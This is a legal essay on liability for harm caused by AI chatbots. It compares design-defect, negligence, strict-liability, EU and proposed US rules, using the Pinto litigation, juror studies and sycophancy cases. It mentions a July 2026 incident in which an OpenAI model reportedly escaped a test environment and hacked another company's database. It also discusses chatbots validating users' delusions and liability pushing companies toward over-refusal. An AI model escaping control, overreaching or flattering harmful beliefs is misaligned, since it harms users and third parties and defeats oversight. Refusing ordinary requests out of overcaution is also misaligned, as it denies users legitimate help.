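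This reply works best when the same people bear the risk and enjoy the benefit, as car buyers mostly do. The nurse benefits from a permissive threshold but bears almost none of the risk. Her willingness to take small risks with her own life is a poor reason to expose a suicidal teenager to a larger risk. The company could answer that nobody knows in advance whose child will have a crisis. That is partly true, but people with a history of depression face far more of the risk than others.

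A rule that convenience can never count against a life would not work either. The company would have to keep lowering the threshold as long as doing so saved anyone, until the chatbot refused to discuss medicines, knives or bridges. Giving deaths extra weight would be more workable. It would also fit Rothstein and Coleman's view that courts can balance costs and benefits and still demand more than ordinary care. Counting each death twice would raise the break-even value at the official figure from $6.10 to $13.20, which would change the result only in fairly close cases.

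### What happened with the Ford Pinto

A company that makes this calculation before releasing a model creates a document that weighs deaths against convenience. In any later lawsuit, the plaintiff's lawyer will want to show it to the jury. Companies have been wary of such documents since the litigation over the 1970s Ford Pinto.

In May 1972 a six-month-old Pinto stalled on a California freeway and another car hit it from behind. The Pinto caught fire. The driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns, and her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, suffered severe and permanently disfiguring burns. According to the California Court of Appeal's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981), Ford's tests had shown that the fuel tank could rupture at 21 miles an hour. A set of changes costing $15.30 a car would have made the tank safe at 34 to 38 miles an hour, about the speed of this crash.

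The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million. The appeals court upheld that amount, citing evidence that Ford had put off the changes by "balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits".

The Ford memo behind the popular story about the Pinto put the cost of a design change at $137.5 million and its benefits at $49.6 million, valuing each death at $200,000. Viscusi, drawing on a 1991 article by the law professor Gary Schwartz, explains that the memo concerned fires after rollovers, not rear-end collisions, and that Ford prepared it in anticipation of a federal safety rule. WardsAuto, a trade publication, adds from the same article that the memo covered American cars generally and was not about Ford's liability in lawsuits.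 Schwartz showed that the popular story gets the memo wrong when it says Ford calculated that it would be cheaper to pay for burn deaths than to make an $11 change to each Pinto. He also put the number of deaths from rear-end Pinto fires at 27, far fewer than many people believed.

A second jury, however, acquitted Ford when Indiana prosecuted the company over another Pinto fire. The law professor Richard Epstein wrote about the trial in 1980.

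Schwartz's corrections do not clear Ford in Grimshaw's case. Viscusi writes that lawyers used the rollover memo in court, but the California Court of Appeal relied on a different report, from 1971, when it described Ford's savings. That report recommended waiting until 1976 to protect the fuel tanks in the affected cars with a "flak suit" or a bladder, a delay that would save Ford $10.9 million. The report is better evidence against Ford than the rollover memo because it concerned the kind of protection that Grimshaw's car lacked.

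In a 1973 memo, a General Motors engineer used the same $200,000 per death to calculate that preventing fuel fires was worth about $2.20 for each new car. In a later case over a Chevrolet Malibu fire, the plaintiffs said that moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59. Viscusi recalculates the benefit at $77 a car by valuing each life at $7 million. This overstates the benefit, because the $7 million is in 2000 prices and the memo dates from 1973. Consumer prices roughly quadrupled over that period, so the adjusted benefit is about $20, which is still more than twice the cost.

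GM therefore erred by putting far too low a value on a life, not by comparing lives with money. The jurors, who awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages in 1999, seem to have objected to the comparison itself. One of them told Reuters, "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them."

### Would jurors accept a better calculation?

Viscusi asked nearly 500 people eligible for jury service whether they would award punitive damages against a carmaker, and how much. In the scenario, the carmaker could have prevented ten expected deaths by spending $40 million on a safer electrical system, or $4 million for each life saved. It kept the old design, and people died.

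| What the company had done | Median punitive award |
|---|---|
| No cost-benefit analysis | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000, based on court awards | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million, the regulators' figure at the time | $10 million |

The company that used the regulators' figure fared worst, although its analysis was the soundest and correctly showed that the change cost more than it was worth. Viscusi suspects that participants treated the $3 million as a starting point and felt they had to exceed it. When the company explained in a follow-up study that similar analyses had led it to make other safety improvements, the median award was $1 million, the same as for a company that had done no analysis.

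Other scholars are more sceptical about this research. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, says the result is unsurprising after the Pinto controversy. He also repeats the popular version of the Pinto story. Vidmar, in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, accuses a 2002 book that Viscusi co-wrote on punitive damages of error and overreaching. Viscusi's participants answered a survey without hearing witnesses or discussing the case with other jurors, who might have changed their minds. He also asked them about punishment rather than whether the design was defective. His real cases are a skewed sample because analyses that never led to a huge verdict attract much less attention.

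Even so, a company's lawyers might reasonably advise against doing such calculations. GM told its staff to avoid words such as "defect", "dangerous" and "safety" in reports. Viscusi thinks fear of lawsuits probably helped produce that culture, though he accepts that the link is unproven. He proposes a legal safe harbour for companies that follow the government's method and use its value of a statistical life. If the analysis showed that a safety feature was not worth its cost, the company could use the analysis in its defence, but a plaintiff could not introduce it separately.

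This protection would suit cars better than chatbots. Even with an official value of life, a chatbot company could still make its own estimates of deaths prevented and answers lost, and those estimates affect the result more. A court could reasonably limit the protection to companies that had tested their estimates and shared the data with outsiders.

California's burden of proof gives companies a reason to do the analysis even without a safe harbour. A company that never estimated its design's risks and benefits will have little to show the jury except opinions that its experts formed after the lawsuit began.

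### Judging every conversation at once

A refusal threshold affects billions of conversations, but jurors may read only one person's conversations in full. They will know how those ended, which can make the danger look more obvious than it did beforehand. Viscusi, in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, reports that mock jurors made especially large errors when a serious harm was very unlikely, and that judges did better. Two deaths in a million conversations would be a harm of that kind. Lempert, in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, disputes the broader claim that hindsight makes juries poor managers of risk.

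Lawsuits also give a one-sided picture of a design's harms, because a bereaved family may sue but nobody hires a lawyer over a lost answer worth $1. A company that responds only to verdicts will tend to make its chatbot refuse too much, although the prospect of losing customers will limit this somewhat. Juries could also reach conflicting conclusions. One might fault a chatbot for continuing to talk to a suicidal user, and another for abruptly ending such a conversation.

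These are good reasons for caution, but not for keeping such cases away from juries. Jurors already judge car designs that affect millions of drivers, and the company has to choose one threshold for many people whether or not a jury reviews it. Risk-utility analysis also gives jurors more guidance than the consumer expectations test, which Twerski and Henderson criticise for leaving design to the "jury's whim". Jurors can notice that a company guessed its figure for lost answers, or never tested its model on long conversations, without calculating a break-even value.

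A judge could ask jurors to answer specific questions instead of just choosing a winner. Jurors might decide whether the stricter threshold would probably have prevented deaths, whether it would have made the chatbot substantially less useful, and whether the refusals would have endangered other people. An appeals court could then see which finding decided the case and check whether evidence supported it.

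## When negligence or a statute fits better than design defect

A company can choose sensible reward weights and a defensible refusal threshold and still hurt people because it released a model before anyone had checked its behavior. A design defect claim is a poor fit for this complaint because a missing test is not a feature of the chatbot.

In a negligence case, the court compares what the company did with what a careful company would have done, so an injured person can base the claim directly on the missing test. Legislators in Europe and the United States have also started to write liability rules for AI. These routes differ mainly in what the injured person must prove.

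### What a design claim misses

Adam Raine's parents allege that Sam Altman moved the launch of GPT-4o to 13 May 2024 to beat Google's Gemini by one day. According to their complaint, which Ramakrishnan quotes, OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week, and Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. If true, this is a good reason to blame OpenAI, but it doesn't identify anything about GPT-4o that should have been different. If the full evaluation had found nothing, OpenAI would have launched the same model later.

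Monitoring causes a similar problem. Suppose a company's software flags worrying conversations and its employees review them. How many reviewers the company needs depends on how good the software is, and vice versa. Jurors in a negligence case can consider the two together, while jurors in a design case would consider only the software. They might not consider even that, because Ramakrishnan doubts that the flagging model is part of the product if it runs separately, checks the output of all the company's models and never interacts with them.

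Product liability also doesn't cover models that a company never sells or distributes. In one of his examples, a company uses an unreleased model as a sales agent on internet message boards. The model validates a stranger's delusions about his brother, and the stranger attacks the brother. The brother has no product liability claim, because nobody distributed the model. The same is true if thieves steal a badly guarded model, or if a developer gives one away without a commercial motive. A real case occurred in July 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked another company's database.

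Courts could interpret distribution more broadly to cover such cases. But everyone in a defective product's chain of distribution can be liable, so a hobbyist who built an app on a free model might be as exposed to liability as the company that trained it.

### How far negligence reaches

Negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today, and Ramakrishnan argues it should remain the main one. The duty to take reasonable care covers testing, monitoring, storage and internal use, whether or not the model is a product.

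A plaintiff who claims that a company negligently skipped a test has to prove that a careful company would have run it and that the result would have prevented his injury. The second point is often hard to prove, but a plaintiff hurt by ChatGPT's April 2025 update would have unusually good evidence. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, which suggests that a bad test result might have stopped the launch. OpenAI could reply that it had launched the update despite its expert testers' doubts. That might help it on causation, but it would badly hurt its argument that it was careful.

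But California still bars evidence of later fixes as proof of negligence, so a plaintiff injured before the withdrawal would have to persuade the judge that he was offering it only to prove causation.

Most plaintiffs will plead both negligence and defective design. This is risky in California because, under the General Motors Blazer ruling, a negligent design claim fails if jurors find no defect. A careful lawyer would therefore base the negligence claim on the testing and the decision to release the model, so that the claim doesn't depend on the design.

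Negligence law seldom compensates people for purely emotional or financial harm. If a carelessly tested chatbot has sexualised conversations with a child and causes severe distress but no physical injury, the developer probably owes the child no duty of care under current doctrine. Ramakrishnan wants courts to recognise a duty to take care not to release AI agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. He finds some support in a 2023 decision of New York's highest court, which allowed a negligence claim against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded an outsider. The new duty would help someone cheated by an automated sales agent, but it would do little for a user who left his job because a chatbot flattered him, since flattery is neither a crime nor a tort.

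### A rule for obvious malfunctions

Proving carelessness is expensive, even when a chatbot's behaviour was plainly unacceptable. The best-qualified experts have often worked for the big AI companies, may still own shares in them, or depend on them for access to models. Ramakrishnan therefore proposes a malfunction rule for negligence cases. A plaintiff who shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way could take the case to the jury without other evidence that the developer was careless. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved it had been careful.

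The rule draws on res ipsa loquitur ("the thing speaks for itself"), an old doctrine that lets jurors infer carelessness from the kind of accident that happened. Product law has a similar rule for flagrant failures, but it doesn't apply when nobody distributed the product.

The difficulty is defining a malfunction. Ramakrishnan suggests three possible definitions:

- behaviour that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it
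- behaviour that violates clear safety expectations, whether of users or of other people
- behaviour that goes against the developer's own specific intentions

The last definition would make the warning against sycophancy in OpenAI's Model Spec much more useful to plaintiffs than it is in a manufacturing defect claim. But companies might respond by publishing vaguer specifications. Ramakrishnan partly addresses this by including intentions a careful developer would have had.

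He considers it an obvious malfunction for a model to validate an evidently psychotic user's delusions. The case of the man with the heart tablets is less clear. If the man had written calmly and mentioned only his doctor and his pills, a jury might see an error of judgement rather than a malfunction, and he would need ordinary evidence of carelessness. He would also still have to prove causation.

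Some scholars prefer to make plaintiffs prove fault because the plaintiffs' investigations expose dangerous practices. Private lawsuits have helped start car recalls, for example. Ramakrishnan thinks it unfair to make someone with a good claim pay for this public benefit. He also points out that plaintiffs would still have a reason to investigate even if they didn't have to prove fault, since proof of recklessness can bring punitive damages.

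### The case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, who would make developers strictly liable for harm their models cause, argues that a negligence claim fails when no reasonable precaution was available. Some dangerous behaviour emerges in ways that "current science cannot predict or prevent", so a court could not name anything the developer should have done differently.

Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be careless. He cites a 1951 English case about a cricket ball that hit a passer-by, in which Lord Reid said people should not play cricket on a ground where it creates a substantial risk. Ramakrishnan's argument seems right, though a jury may find it harder to call a company careless for launching a model than for skipping a test. The disagreement hardly matters for sycophancy, because researchers had published ways to measure it by 2023.

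His more persuasive objection is that a company liable for every misuse of its model, however careful it has been, would withhold useful answers. It pays for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit, so it has a reason to refuse any request whose answer someone might misuse. Weil would offset this by subsidising AI development. But a general subsidy doesn't make it any cheaper to answer a particular risky question, so the company would still refuse too much.

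Ramakrishnan also argues that strict liability gives a developer weaker incentives when the possible harm exceeds its assets. He imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets that can choose among three levels of safety work for a model that could cause $200 billion of damage. The last two columns follow from his figures, assuming the developer cares only about its average costs.

| Safety work | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Company's expected loss under strict liability | Total cost to the company |
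|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $205 million |

Under strict liability the company chooses the basic level, although moving to the advanced level would prevent $1 billion of expected damage for an extra $40 million. Under negligence, the company chooses the advanced level if courts accept it as reasonable care, because it then pays $50 million and owes no damages. But if courts require the comprehensive level, the basic level is again the cheapest, at $60 million compared with $200 million for the comprehensive level. So Ramakrishnan's argument works only if courts don't set the standard too high. The argument also matters much more for engineered pandemics than for sycophancy, which is unlikely to bankrupt a large developer.

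He is open to a narrow version of strict liability for egregious malfunctions, partly because such behaviour is already strong evidence of carelessness.

### Does liability discourage testing?

A company that tests for sycophancy may create evidence against itself. If its staff report that the model endorses delusions and the company releases it anyway, the report proves that the company knew of the danger, and a jury may award punitive damages. If the company doesn't test, an injured user has to find the evidence himself.

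Makers of other dangerous products have the same incentive, but Ramakrishnan thinks it is especially worrying in AI companies. Regulators can force carmakers and chemical companies to investigate and report dangers. Hardly anyone outside the leading AI companies has the expertise and access to study their newest models, so the public depends on those companies to look for risks.

The legal rule has some effect on a company's incentive to test. In a negligence case, careful testing counts in the company's favour. In a design defect case it counts for much less, although California's burden of proof still gives the company a reason to have test results. Under strict liability, testing doesn't count in its favour, and evidence that a model causes harm costs the company more because the plaintiff needs to prove little else. But a company that must pay for every injury has a good reason to find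 the faults it can fix cheaply.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could add extra damages when a developer fails to investigate or disclose the harm it has caused, or doesn't hire independent evaluators. He also suggests that directors could be personally liable after some catastrophes. He doubts these measures would be enough, and concludes that governments must require companies to investigate risks before anyone is hurt. California and New York have passed laws that require large developers to adopt safety protocols, but these laws cover catastrophes such as major cyberattacks and don't address flattery.

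### The European Union's directive

Directive 2024/2853 updates the European Union's 1985 product liability rules. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products regardless of fault and expressly covers software and AI. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety people are entitled to expect. This resembles the American consumer expectations test, but Ramakrishnan reads the European standard as covering everyone's legitimate expectations, not just the consumer's. On that reading, the standard would suit a claim involving a bystander such as Suzanne Adams, who may never have used ChatGPT.

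The directive doesn't require the claimant to propose a better design. According to the law firm Covington (2025), it also lets courts presume part of the case:

- They may presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.
- They may presume causation if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect.
- They may presume a defect, causation or both if the claimant still faces excessive technical difficulties after disclosure and shows that what he is trying to prove is likely.

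The last presumption fits language models well, since a claimant who couldn't retrain the company's model might only have to show that it was probably defective. Manufacturers are also responsible for defects that arise while a product remains under their control, including those caused by a failure to supply security and software updates. This helps with some complaints about poor monitoring, since a chatbot normally stays on the company's servers.

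Courts will be able to order companies to disclose evidence, but probably not to run new experiments. Finland's draft law would limit judges to deciding how a company presents existing evidence. Denmark's would also let them order a company to compile existing information into new documents, but that is still far less than ordering it to train another model.

Most countries that have published drafts are keeping the development risk defence, which protects a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The defence depends on what was discoverable, not on what the company knew, so skipping a test that already exists doesn't help a company qualify for it.

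Member states have to pass national laws implementing the directive by 9 December 2026. By August, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had passed theirs, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Another 12 countries had drafts, and seven had taken early steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Some countries have probably finished since, as Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were aiming for the autumn. People in the slowest countries may still have to rely on older rules for a while.

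The drafts also differ in ways that could decide a case. Finland allows no development risk defence, and both Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may make the presumptions easier to obtain. Reed Smith questions whether the directive permits that wording.

The new rules cover only products that reach the market after 8 December 2026 (the original text said 9 December but was later corrected), so they will not help anyone hurt by the 2025 versions of ChatGPT. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) predicts that court decisions will take some time to clarify how the rules work.

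### The AI LEAD Act

U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over them. According to Hawley's office, in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, the bill would encourage companies to design systems safely instead of rushing them to market.

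Under the bill, a claimant could sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise or an unreasonably dangerous product. Published summaries conflict on who has the burden of proof under the alternative-design provision. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* says the developer must prove that it adopted a reasonable alternative design or that none existed. PolicyRisk says the claimant must prove the claim on the balance of the evidence, though courts could infer a defect in some incidents. If Public Knowledge is right, the bill would help plaintiffs at least as much as California's rule does. If the claimant has to prove the alternative, the burden would be roughly the same as under current Texas law.

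The bill would override state law only where the two conflict, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, so a plaintiff in California could perhaps still use that state's rule. It would also apply to harm that happened before it became law. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* says this raises concerns about fairness and due process.

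The bill gained two more sponsors in March 2026 but was still in the Senate Judiciary Committee in the middle of the year, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*. Unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### A model bill for the states

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a template for state legislatures. The act would classify powerful AI models as products even when companies deliver them as a service. A developer could not defend itself by saying that its model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

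Under the bill, states would keep their existing tests for defects, but courts would also have to consider three groups of factors. One is whether people could realistically understand, direct and stop the model. Another is the company's safety protocols, including refusal behaviour and monitoring after release. The last is whether the company tested the model reasonably before release, including for its capacity to cause severe psychological harm, and tested it again after significant changes. The bill would therefore bring much of the conduct that Ramakrishnan thinks belongs in negligence into product claims, while leaving negligence claims intact.

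Developers would have to keep records of tests, incidents and the model's behaviour for at least six years after release. If a company failed to produce them, the court could assume that any factor they were relevant to weighed against the company. This would discourage companies from deleting embarrassing results. It would be less help to a plaintiff injured by a model that nobody tested, because the court could infer only that the testing was inadequate, which the plaintiff can already prove. The plaintiff would still need evidence of a safer design in any state that requires it.

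Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, objects that the AI LEAD Act could make small open-source developers liable for what strangers do with their models. A company such as OpenAI can afford to pay an occasional verdict, but a few engineers sharing a free model can't. The objection applies even more strongly to the model bill, which would keep a developer liable for a modified model if the developer should have known that releasing the original would make the modification possible. Anyone can modify an open model. The bill sets a threshold for training runs, at a suggested 10²⁶ calculations, but it also covers anyone who develops or controls a model capable of causing death or severe psychological harm, which could include the developer of a small chatbot.

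Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, objects to technology-specific statutes. He argues that they go out of date and protect established companies, which help write them, and that the common law already provides remedies. This is a reasonable criticism of a long statutory list of testing practices. It is weaker against a statutory sentence declaring that a chatbot is a product, because judges have disagreed about that for years and a legislature could settle it at once.

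### One untested model under each rule

Suppose a company trains its first chatbot partly on users' approval and launches it. Its staff have discussed sycophancy, but nobody tests for it. The company's policy is to hold back any model that fails a safety test. The chatbot tells the man that his suspicion about the tablets makes sense, and jurors accept that this reply put him in intensive care. Nobody has trained a less sycophantic version, and his expert has no experimental evidence.

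| Rule | What he has to prove about the company or its chatbot | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Design defect under section 2(b) | A feasible and safer way to train it | He loses |
| Ordinary negligence | A careful company would have tested for sycophancy, and the test would have stopped the launch | He probably wins |
| Negligence with the malfunction rule | The reply was a clear malfunction | He reaches the jury without further proof of carelessness |
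| Weil's strict liability | The model caused the injury | He wins |
| EU directive | The chatbot was less safe than people are entitled to expect, perhaps with the help of a presumption | He probably wins |
| AI LEAD Act | Possibly a safer design, depending on who has the burden of proof | Unclear |
| Model bill | A defect under the state's own test, with the missing test counting against the company | It depends on the state |

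The plaintiff loses under section 2(b) because he has strong evidence about the company's conduct and almost none about a different model. If he had a good ablation but the company had tested thoroughly, his position would be reversed, and he could win under section 2(b) but would probably lose in ordinary negligence.

Thorough testing would make no difference under Weil's rule. It would make little difference in most of Europe, unless the company could show that nobody could have detected the fault at the time. Under the stronger malfunction rule, testing would give the company a real chance of persuading the jury that it had been careful.

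If the company never released the model but used it as a sales agent on a message board, where the man encountered it, his design claim fails however good his ablation is. The model bill might still help him because its definition of a deployer includes a company that uses a model for its own purposes, but a court could decide that the state's product law still requires a sale. His negligence claim is as strong as before.
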